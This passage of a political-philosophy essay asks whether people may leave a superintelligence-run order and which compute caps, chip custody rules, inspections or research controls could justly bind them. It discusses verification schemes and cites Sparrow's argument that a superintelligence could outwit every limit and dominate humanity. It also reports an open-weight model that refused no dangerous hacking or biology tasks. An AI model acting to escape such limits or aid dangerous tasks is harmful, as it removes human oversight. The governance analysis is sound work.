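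A ban could set numerical limits instead of using a vague word like "dangerous". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training an AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither. The treaty would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department or a hospital could reach the limit.

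These limits are clear, but they are also strict and changeable. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two AI models from 2025, each took at least four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The treaty's governing council, which would begin with only the United States and China, could change the limits, and the restrictions on research might expand too. Scher and colleagues have a good reason to allow such changes, because the computation needed to train a dangerous AI keeps falling and a fixed limit would gradually stop protecting anyone. But whoever updates the limits also has power over much of the island's science and industry.

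The pressure to extend that power could be strong. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. If an AI is better than any human institution at every task, there will always be a reason to give it another. Rost calls the pressure to expand its mandate "structural and unrelenting". An order that began by inspecting data centres might move on to university courses and then to the private conversations of people who had taken them, and each step could reduce the risk a little.

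Rost nevertheless thinks that better institutions could probably deal with this problem, for instance by setting explicit boundaries that courts can enforce. The islanders and the order could agree on a list of activities that no later interpretation may forbid, and require both sides to approve any tightening of the ban. But somebody might discover a much cheaper way to train a dangerous AI while the two sides were still negotiating. The order could be allowed to impose a temporary restriction that would end after 90 days unless the islanders or an independent court approved it. Even this carries some risk, because governments tend to keep and extend emergency powers.

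### Free only at someone else's discretion

Pettit is best known for his account of freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at its own discretion, whether or not it ever does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) explains that the slave was the Roman model of an unfree person, however much the master let the slave do. Pettit does not think all interference is domination. Citizens who control their government can live under its laws without being dominated, because the government has to act on their terms.

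In his work on international relations, Pettit applies this idea to whole peoples. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects from each other well, but nothing would force it to keep doing so. The citizens of an independent state can also be unfree if a foreign power can block their government's decisions, since they no longer fully control that government. Pettit proposes a "straight-talk test" for peoples, which they pass if their representatives can deal frankly with each other and nobody is forced to talk like a supplicant or entitled to talk like a master.

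Suppose the order promises to intervene only if the island's research becomes unacceptably dangerous, and it alone decides when that is. Even if it never intervened, the island's ministers would have to keep guessing what might displease it. To be safe, they might cancel a harmless computing project or tone down a speech that criticised the order.

Now suppose that the conditions specify which activities they forbid, where inspectors may go and what the order must do before it closes anything, and that the islanders can challenge a closure before judges whom the order does not control. The inspectors might visit as often as before, but the ministers could look up what the island was allowed to do and would not need to flatter anyone. This is why limits set by known rules are easier to reconcile with freedom than limits set at will. Publishing the rules is not enough, because a slave owner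 who writes down his rules still dominates his slaves if he can change them whenever he likes. Something must also hold the order to its rules.

It may be impossible to hold a superintelligence to any commitment. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a superintelligence that cared about people would dominate them. He says government power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that governments must justify what they do and citizens must be able to check them, in the last resort by overthrowing them. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that outwitted every attempt to limit it. People would survive only because it wanted them to, much as pets depend on their owners, and they would have a strong incentive to please it. Sparrow thinks that even an AI that never wanted to hurt anyone would dominate people unless it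 was unable to hurt them, and he doubts that people could build such limits into a superintelligence.

If Sparrow is right, dropping the conditions would not make the islanders free. An order with an overwhelming lead could still crush an island that had seceded unconditionally, so the islanders would be independent only at its discretion. Sparrow uses this argument as a reason not to build a superintelligence. Once one exists, the argument applies to everyone within its reach, whether or not they have seceded.

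Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so conditions can still make it better or worse. A ban would take away some of the islanders' means of resistance, and permanent inspections would give the order detailed knowledge of the island and an excuse to send in troops. If the order invaded an island that had left without conditions, everyone would at least recognise it as an invasion. But an agreement could also restrict the order, for example by forbidding it to influence the island's elections. Such an agreement might leave the islanders freer than independence without one, but only if a rival superintelligence, or some safeguard within the order, made the order comply. Rost is pessimistic about safeguards. A right to overrule the AI is of little use if using it would take superhuman abilities, and Rost thinks that domination under a permanent gap in ability calls for new political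 theory rather than better institutions.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts that domination is always bad. Luck points out that Sparrow's argument would also be a reason to hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere with people even more easily. Luck imagines a future in which new technologies slowly corrupt humanity, until people set out to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. A superintelligence able to act against human interests would stop them, while one without that ability would let them proceed. Luck prefers the first, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons.

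This is a good defence of a power to prevent atrocities, but it does not justify supervising people who are not planning any. Luck accepts that interference has to be worth the loss of freedom. It is right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but probably not from scolding the child a little too harshly. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

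An order might also claim that its supervision made individual islanders freer, for instance by protecting them from their own police. *The Domination of States* (2016), which is about human states, argues that such benefits cannot justify dominating a state, because anyone who dominates a state also dominates its people, even if its government does not represent them. Pettit, by contrast, thinks that only representative states can object to being dominated. Whichever view is right, the danger from rival AI is not a reason to reform the island's police.

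### Dependence on the order

The same chips and methods that could produce a dangerous AI can also help people design drugs, run factories and find flaws in software. Islanders who gave up those chips and methods would have to get many of these benefits from the order. Compensation of the kind Nozick demanded would make the islanders better off, but it would also give the order something to withhold. A government that depends on the order for medicines will be careful about what it says. Pettit counts a threat to withhold important assistance as one way an outside body can dominate a people.

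The order could reduce the problem by keeping the ban narrow. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI applications, and would restrict only research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They also hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside chips will eventually let people use more chips for safe purposes, with fewer inspections. The islanders might welcome that, unless the mechanisms also let the order switch off their hospitals' computers.

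Some dependence would be unavoidable even without a ban. An island of two million people would probably import most of its medicines and nearly all its advanced chips, as small countries do now. But small countries today can usually switch suppliers if one becomes threatening, whereas the neighbours of a singleton would have no other supplier. The argument from dependence is therefore much stronger against a singleton than against an order that has rivals.

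Even without advanced AI, the islanders might depend less on the order for computer security than one would expect. A superintelligence could probably break into most ordinary software, but Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that a mathematical proof that a system is secure holds however intelligent the attacker is. The core of one operating system, seL4, already has such a proof. The islanders could use software like this and check the proofs themselves.

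These proofs rely on the chips matching their designs, but a manufacturer could have hidden a back door in them. Peterson and colleagues describe a type of processor in which a useful back door would be almost impossible to hide. The processor would perform at least ten times worse than ordinary chips for the same cost, so they do not expect businesses to adopt it. People who had left to live without advanced AI might accept slow computers. But they would still need protection against missiles and engineered viruses, and slow computers would not help them develop new drugs.

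### People who never agreed

The descendants of the islanders who accept the conditions will live under a ban they never voted for. Lindsay and Wellman's doubts about agreements that bind later generations apply to those descendants as much as to a town that seceded from the island.

The order could give them the same answer as the town, that the ban rests on the danger to outsiders, not on a promise. Everyone grows up under some laws they did not choose, including laws against murder. This is a good answer while the danger lasts, but it would not justify keeping the ban once better defences had made the forbidden technology harmless or the islanders had learned to build it safely.

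The first generation may also be unable to give up some rights on behalf of later ones. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), which is about government after the nation-state, argues that nobody can surrender the right to know about other communities, because people who do not know the alternatives cannot use a right to leave. Its example is North Korea, where people may believe they live in the best country in the world because the government censors information about other countries. A community may tell its members that the outside world is depraved, but may not cut them off from it. If this is right, the founders could refuse to use the order's technology but could not hide its existence from their children.

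Knowing about the order would help the children only if it would admit them. Those who wanted better medicine or advanced AI could then move there. But anyone who wanted both advanced AI and a life outside the order could not have both while the ban lasted, so it matters whether the ban can end.

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. That condition makes more sense than an arbitrary date, but it would be awkward for an AI-governed order, because the islanders could point to the order's own AI as proof that somebody already knows how to do this safely and say that the ban should end now. The ban could instead expire every 25 years unless the order can show that it is still needed. Some islanders might secretly prepare to build an AI as soon as the ban expired, so the order would need to review the danger well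 before then. Still, each generation would hear the reasons for the ban and could answer them.

### Safety through powers that check each other

People who find these arguments convincing may prefer exit without such conditions, but they then need another way to protect everyone else. Peterson and colleagues suggest having many AIs, working for different people and purposes, keep each other in check, although their subject is how to avoid rule by a single AI, not secession.

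Peterson and colleagues borrow Karl Popper's idea that "Who should rule?" is the wrong question, because it assumes that there must be a single ruler. In their view, a superintelligence that took over the world would be a benevolent dictator at best. Designers who knew how to give it the right goals should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could spread its abilities among many AIs instead. Peterson and colleagues compare this approach to the United States Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design a perfect government. They think the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years.

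In a world like this, the islanders could leave and keep their data centre. If their AI attacked anyone, the other AIs would try to stop it. The islanders would also help watch everyone else, so they would have a better chance of passing Pettit's straight-talk test than if they were only being watched.

Peterson and colleagues accept that such a system would still need a lot of monitoring. They propose a network of automatic monitors that watch each other and report to humans only when they detect something on a list agreed in advance. The US National Security Agency tried something similar with a programme called ThinThread, which kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections.

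The main weakness of the proposal is that it could start a war. The powers could design weapons and defences before anyone was able to build them, and each would worry that another might finish first and attack. Each would then have a reason to strike first, even if none of them wanted to fight. Peterson and colleagues call this a "Hobbesian Trap" and say they see no simple answer to it. The danger would be smaller if all the powers put their defences in place at the same moment, but it is hard to see who could arrange that. Every group that seceded with its own AI would make the problem worse, because the existing powers would face one more possible attacker.

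The proposal would not remove the conditions either. The defensive network would have an "effective monopoly of force" and would act at once against any monitor that malfunctioned. Peterson and colleagues also admit that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. Letting the islanders opt out would leave a gap in the network, so in practice they would have to accept permanent inspection. Unlike islanders under a singleton, they would help run the inspections, and no power could change the rules alone. That would be a real gain in freedom, but they would still not have the final say over their own territory.

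That arrangement would also be hard to reach if a singleton already ruled the world, because the singleton would have to help create its own rivals. Islanders there would probably have to choose between staying and accepting conditions on their exit.

### Five questions about any condition

They could judge each condition by asking:

- What does it forbid? A ban on training AI above a stated size would leave most of life on the island alone, while a ban on "dangerous technology" could close a hospital laboratory.
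- Who interprets it? The islanders are much safer if an independent court decides what the words mean than if the order does.
- How far does inspection reach? Visits to registered data centres are much less intrusive than monitoring everyone's homes and messages.
- Does it lapse? A condition that ends unless the order can justify renewing it is fairer to later generations than a permanent one.
- What do the islanders get in return? Things the order cannot easily take back, such as factories on the island, are worth more than promises.

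Good answers to some of these questions can make up for bad answers to others. The islanders might accept very intrusive inspections for five years while they took their data centre apart, but refuse much lighter ones that would never end. A bad answer about who interprets the condition would be harder to make up for. If the order alone decides what the condition means, it can also decide where its inspectors may go, whether the danger has passed and how much it owes the islanders.

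## How dangerous a departing group could become, and what checking it would take

How much inspection an order needs depends on how soon the islanders could build something dangerous and whether anyone outside would notice. There is a good deal of evidence on both points, but all of it comes from a world without superintelligence, where rival companies develop AI and some give it away. It therefore shows how fast dangerous abilities spread when nobody is trying very hard to stop them.

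### What the islanders could keep

Even without their data centre, islanders who left today could keep a lot of AI on a few hard drives. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) anyone can download, run and modify. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these trail the best closed models, which companies sell without releasing the parameters. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

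Other measurements give similar gaps. On a different index of general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the leading open-weight model of October 2026 with earlier closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

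These figures may make open-weight models look closer to the best than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public but eight to ten months where they were private. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. A short lag also doesn't mean a small group could have trained these models, since the companies that trained them had large data centres.

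The islanders could use a model that somebody else had trained. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored, together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to run a model with a trillion parameters if each parameter takes up one byte. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best AI from a year or less before. A limit on chips therefore does much more to stop people from training a powerful AI than from using one that already exists.

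Nobody would be supervising a departing group's use of an open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports, citing the nonprofit SaferAI, that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in one evaluation. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer enforce any safeguards.

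An AI-governed order could keep its own systems secret, so that the islanders left with only the systems that were public before it took over. If those were harmless, the order would mainly have to worry about what the islanders could train for themselves.

### Who makes the chips

The islanders could not make the chips for that training. Scher and colleagues describe a very narrow supply chain. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Most are made with a process that probably only two or three factories can run. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need.

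AI chips usually last only a few years. An order that controlled the factories could stop selling to the island and wait for its data centre to wear out, without sending anyone there. Scher and colleagues note that chip production is concentrated, except that China is developing its own supply chain. An order with a near-equal rival would have the same difficulty, because the rival could sell the islanders the chips that the order refused them.

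### The rules of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence. An order already run by a superintelligence would be using the treaty's rules for a different purpose, but they are specific enough to show what it would take to check a territory for dangerous AI.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 training operations. Since many people have copies of them, the treaty would limit further training of such models to 10^23 operations. Anyone training a new AI in the monitored range, from 10^22 to 10^24, would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the training in writing, and only techniques on an approved list could be used. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses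 such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would update its register of them every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show whether anyone was using the chips for forbidden training. If there was credible evidence about another site, the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

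The limits would cover research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on designing better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would still be allowed.

### Leaving the treaty, and staying outside it

A member would judge for itself whether it had grounds to withdraw. But during the one-year notice period, it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, so that the other members could certify that it could no longer train or use dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such strict terms. The terms directly address the commitment problem, because the other members would not have to trust a country that no longer had the means to break its promises.

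After that, the country would be in the same position as one that had never joined. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips, including the processors in phones. Its people could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would be watching, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could forbid this too.

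The inspection rules apply to members. For outsiders, the treaty relies on members' intelligence services, the refusal of supplies and, as a last resort, force. Members that used force would need credible evidence that the outsider was working towards superintelligence, and would have to publish their reasons and stop once the danger was over. They could not annex territory or change the government. But only members could formally complain about misuse of this power, so a country that had left could not formally object to an attack on itself.

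In effect, the treaty lets members keep their chips if they accept inspectors, while countries that stay outside avoid inspectors but have to do without large groups of chips. Staying outside would suit the islanders who want to live without advanced AI, apart from the threat of force and the trouble of getting ordinary electronics. The islanders who want to build their own AI could not do so inside or outside the treaty.

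### How fast training gets cheaper

All these numerical limits depend on dangerous AI taking a lot of computation to train, but the amount needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. Scher and colleagues point out that a single discovery can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

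Newer data suggest that AI progress has accelerated, though they do not give a new figure for this fall. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of how well the company's models predict unseen text before the training that turns them into assistants. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed this record for the research organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the prediction error (measured as the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

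A model can predict text better because its developers used more chips or better methods, but only better methods would help a group with few chips. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that much of OpenAI's jump in text prediction came from applying two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power at about the same time, after the company had failed for two years to scale up the stage of training where models learn to predict text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI ability show no matching jump. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

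So threefold a year is still a reasonable figure to calculate with, but it may be too low.

### What sixteen chips could do

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses for counting. In practice nobody reaches that speed throughout a long training run. If the islanders had 16 of them and achieved 40 per cent of it, then in a year (about 31.5 million seconds) they could perform

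16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations.

Sixteen unmonitored chips would reach 10^22 in 18 days but would take five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume higher speeds and get about a week and two years. On either estimate, someone with that many chips could easily pass the threshold at which training needs approval, but would take years to reach the one at which it is forbidden.

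Suppose that training an AI with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, which would take the 16 chips 500 years. If the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, it will be 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* after *t* years, so it will reach 10^24 after about four years. A year and a half later, the 16 chips could complete the training in a year. The table also shows results for other rates, which I chose only for comparison.

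| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 16 chips could do it in a year | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| 1.2-fold | 25 | 34 | 51 |

At the threefold rate, an order that wanted to keep this ability out of reach would have to start lowering the training ceiling after about four years and the chip limit after about six, then cut both by two-thirds every year. After ten years a single H100 could do the work in about seven weeks, and the order would soon have to police home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty lets its director-general tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council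 approves it.

The starting figure of 10^26 is an assumption, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would take. If the true figure were 100 times higher, every date in the threefold row would be about four years later.

An order could avoid some of this tightening by limiting results instead of computation. Pachocki proposes prediction error as a shared measure for safety standards, and a limit on it would not need tightening each time someone found a way to train with less computation. But the order would have to test the islanders' models, which is more intrusive than counting their chips. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

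### What limits on research would achieve

If restrictions on research slowed the yearly fall from threefold to 1.5-fold, the order could keep the 16-chip limit unchanged for about 15 years instead of six. This is the main argument for controlling research, and a strong one, because the alternative is to keep reducing the number of computers people may own.

It is less clear that the order would have to control research on the island. The threefold fall is the work of AI researchers around the world, many of whom experiment on enormous computers. A few hundred islanders with 16 chips could hardly match that pace alone. If the order stopped publishing its own discoveries, the computation needed for training would probably fall much more slowly on the island, even if its universities could study whatever they liked.

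Having small computers would also slow the islanders' progress on algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A group with few chips would gain less from such techniques and would have trouble discovering them.

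The dates in the table could be too late for two reasons. A small team might make one discovery as important as the transformer, which at the threefold rate would bring the dates forward by almost two years. The islanders might also have AI to help them. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson judges that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of computing power, though such a shortage could still appear. Scher and colleagues say that once an AI can do a substantial share of AI research, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, and that this would be more invasive. Which models the islanders have when they leave may therefore matter most.

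### From declarations to control of research

The order could choose from a range of measures, which the table lists roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Measure | What the order would do | What the island would still govern |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Receive a regular list of large groups of chips and high-risk laboratories | Everything, though it could not keep those sites secret |
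| Watching from outside and controlling supply | Use satellites and sales records, and sell only chips it can track | Everything on its own land, but with little choice of supplier |
| Inspection of declared sites | Keep inspectors, cameras and seals in data centres | Nearly everything outside those buildings |
| Inspection of suspected sites | Enter any building at a day's notice if it has evidence | Its laws and services, but it could not refuse entry |
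| Custody of chips | Hold the large groups of chips, or be able to switch them off | Most things, but no AI project that the order opposed |
| Control of research | Approve projects, interview scientists and follow their careers | Its universities only in fields the order considered safe |

Declarations are worth little unless somebody can check them, but they make checking easier. If the island has declared three data centres and satellite images show a fourth, the order can ask specifically about the fourth.

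Inspecting declared sites has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and keeps over 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present. A data centre could also be set up to need less watching. With the methods of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables and check that nobody had replaced them. The islanders could then use AI in their hospitals without being able to train a powerful one.

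Entering suspected sites is more intrusive because the order would no longer be confined to a few buildings. How intrusive it would be depends heavily on the limits. The island's government would remain in charge of ordinary life if inspectors it had helped to choose made twenty visits a year, but not if the order had unlimited power to search homes.

Custody of chips is hard to place in the ranking because the burden it imposes depends so much on what the islanders want. Those who want to live without advanced AI could hand over their large groups of chips once, which would leave the order much less to inspect and might be easier for them to bear than years of visits. For the others, custody would end the project they left for. Scher and colleagues suggest intermediate forms for treaty members that worry about withdrawals. For example, each side could install switches that permanently shut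 down the other's chips, or the chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. An island that shared control of such a switch would be a good deal safer from the order than one whose chips the order could turn off on its own.

Control of research reaches furthest into people's lives, since it applies to what they know and whom they talk to, but it need not affect many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The island's proportionate share of those 70,000 would be fewer than 20 people, though with good universities it might have several times as many. Each of them could expect interviews about their work and questions when they changed jobs, and the order might place auditors in some of their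 laboratories. Their students would also notice that some subjects were not taught.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse such powers, but argue that racing to build superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a reasonable defence of a treaty that prevents superintelligence, but it doesn't justify research controls in an AI-governed order, where power is already that concentrated and the controls would concentrate it further.

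### Defending without inspecting

An order might try to get by with only the first two measures in the table. It would watch from outside, control the supply of chips, and rely on its own defences for the rest.

This looks feasible for large data centres. Scher and colleagues say that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 chips would take about ten months to perform 10^26 operations. So human intelligence services could probably spot a site large enough to train our hypothetical dangerous AI within a year, and a superintelligence would presumably do better. After about four years at the threefold rate, however, 100 chips could do the same work in the same time, and they might fit in an ordinary office building.

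Watching from outside also works much better when the island is supposed to have no data centre, because finding a large one is enough to show that the islanders have broken the agreement. If they were allowed to keep theirs, a satellite could confirm that it was running, but its heat and power use would give only clues about what it was computing. The order would have to send inspectors or accept the risk. Islanders who want their own AI would therefore face more inspection than those who do not, even if the order wanted to inspect as little as possible.

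The order could rely on its defences more against some dangers than others. In computer security, cheaper training would help the order as well as the islanders, and the order would have far more chips. It could use its better AI to find and repair weaknesses before anyone on the island could exploit them. Governments are already moving towards this approach. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took them to believe that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands any longer, and that organisations had to prepare for attacks.

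A lead of a few months helps defenders only if they act quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An order that ran most of the world's computers could install fixes everywhere at once, which no software company can do today.

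Scher and colleagues are sceptical of relying on defence because they think some new technologies will be cheap to attack with and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, they think attackers may have an opening first. They were writing about defenders who do not yet have a superintelligence. An order with an overwhelming lead would have had time to prepare before it let anyone go, so the second argument, about an early opening, has less force there than the first. Both would apply if a rival superintelligence kept the island supplied with chips.

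An order with an overwhelming lead could probably let the AI-free islanders go without stationing anyone there, at least for the first several years. It would take away their large groups of chips, sell them only a few replacements, watch from above, and ask to visit only if it saw something suspicious. As training became cheaper, it would have to rely more on its defences or ask for more access.

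Biology is the exception, because limits on chips would not reveal what was happening in a laboratory. The order would have to inspect laboratories unless vaccines and air filters had already made its own people much harder to infect. Those defences would also protect people from any laboratory the order had missed on its own territory.

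## How much proof is needed to stop a group in advance, and who may judge it

Inspectors and satellites would rarely give the order proof that the islanders were building something catastrophic. They might find that a university had bought more chips than it seemed to need, or that a laboratory had stopped publishing its work. Either could have an innocent explanation, and it might be too late to act by the time the order had ruled that out. Governments have a similar problem when they consider attacking a country that has not attacked them, and most of the careful thinking about how much evidence is needed to act in advance concerns war.

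### Imminent attacks and possible ones

In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, militiamen on the British side crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer helping to supply the rebels. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in 1841 that the need for such an attack had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

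Force that passes Webster's test is pre-emptive because it answers an attack that is about to begin, while preventive force answers a danger that may arise later. The philosopher Jeff McMahan writes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that lawyers disagree about whether the UN Charter allows even pre-emption but agree that preventive war is illegal. He thinks preventive war could be morally right in very rare cases.

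The political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, finds Webster's test too strict. He would let a state strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that the other side clearly intends harm and is actively preparing for it, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had announced that Egypt's goal in any war would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to fire first. But Egypt could keep its regular army at the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long.

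Walzer does not accept that a neighbour's growing power is enough of a threat to justify a preventive war. Such a war kills soldiers who "may or may not represent a distant danger" and who have so far done nothing wrong.

Islanders who wanted to live without advanced AI would meet none of Walzer's three conditions. A group training its own powerful AI might meet the second and third, but not the first if it sincerely wished everyone well. Such a group could still lose control of its AI, so a test for AI would probably have to count recklessness as well as hostility.

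The philosopher David Luban comes closer to such a test in *Preventive War* (2004). He thinks a general permission to fight preventive wars would lead to too many of them, and defends only a restricted version aimed at rogue states. He excludes threats whose gravity has nothing to do with the target's deliberate actions. An island would therefore not become a target just because it had good universities, but the threat from an AI that escaped its makers might still qualify, since they would have built the AI deliberately.

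### What the target has done

McMahan asks what a person must have done before others may use force against him. In one of his cases, a man is about to become temporarily paralysed, and an enemy has written out a plan in a diary to kill him while he is helpless. The police do not believe the man, and he cannot escape. McMahan thinks the man may kill his enemy first, even though the attack is at least a week away.

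In another case, a five-year-old who has committed no crime has a combination of genes that gives him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. McMahan says it might be permissible to keep him away from other people for life, as a kind of quarantine, but this would still wrong him. Society would have to compensate him, perhaps by going to great lengths to give him a normal and happy life. Killing him would be disproportionate if quarantine would work.

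The evidence against the child may be stronger than the evidence against the enemy. But the enemy has started to carry out a plan, which makes him liable to attack, meaning that force would not wrong him. Refusing to let a group leave because of what it might build is much more like quarantining the child. The order might have a good enough reason to refuse, but the islanders would not have made themselves liable to that treatment.

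McMahan also thinks that an earlier offence can make a country liable to preventive attack if the offence helps to cause the later danger and is evidence of it. If Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have been breaking the 1991 Gulf War ceasefire. That breach alone would not have justified a war, but together with the danger it might have. Walzer makes a similar exception for arms build-ups that violate an agreed limit.

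This is a strong argument for conditional exit over refusal. To justify refusing exit, the order has to predict what the islanders will do. If it lets them leave under a clear limit on training compute, it only has to find out whether they have exceeded the limit, and a breach would be an offence of roughly the kind McMahan describes. But the argument works only if the order has enough time to act between the breach and the catastrophe. The islanders must also have had good reason to respect the limit, because breaking a rule that nobody had any right to impose is not an offence.

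Sometimes the last chance to act comes well before any attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating, because bombing it afterwards would have spread radioactive material. McMahan considers this a strong candidate for justified prevention. He says the raid caused no casualties, though other accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Historians still dispute whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove the programme underground. A dangerous AI could present the same problem, because once it was trained, its makers could copy it to other computers and destroying the data centre would achieve little.

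### Preventive force under supervision

Allen Buchanan, whose remedial-right theory would give the islanders no right to leave a just order, is also a leading defender of preventive force. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), he and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a way to supervise it. They observe that waiting brings better evidence but can make action more difficult. Britain and France had more reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop.

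Under their proposal, a state that wanted to use preventive force would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the UN Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body judge its actions afterwards. If the body found that the state had misrepresented the danger or used disproportionate force, the state would face sanctions, which could include compensation. It might have to put money in escrow beforehand to guarantee payment, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. States that had wrongly opposed the action could also face penalties. If the Security Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

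The philosopher Steven Lee made the main objection in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). He argued that Buchanan and Keohane had not shown how a state could be liable to attack for aggression that others only expect from it. A committee might weigh the evidence carefully and still authorise an attack on people who had done nothing wrong.

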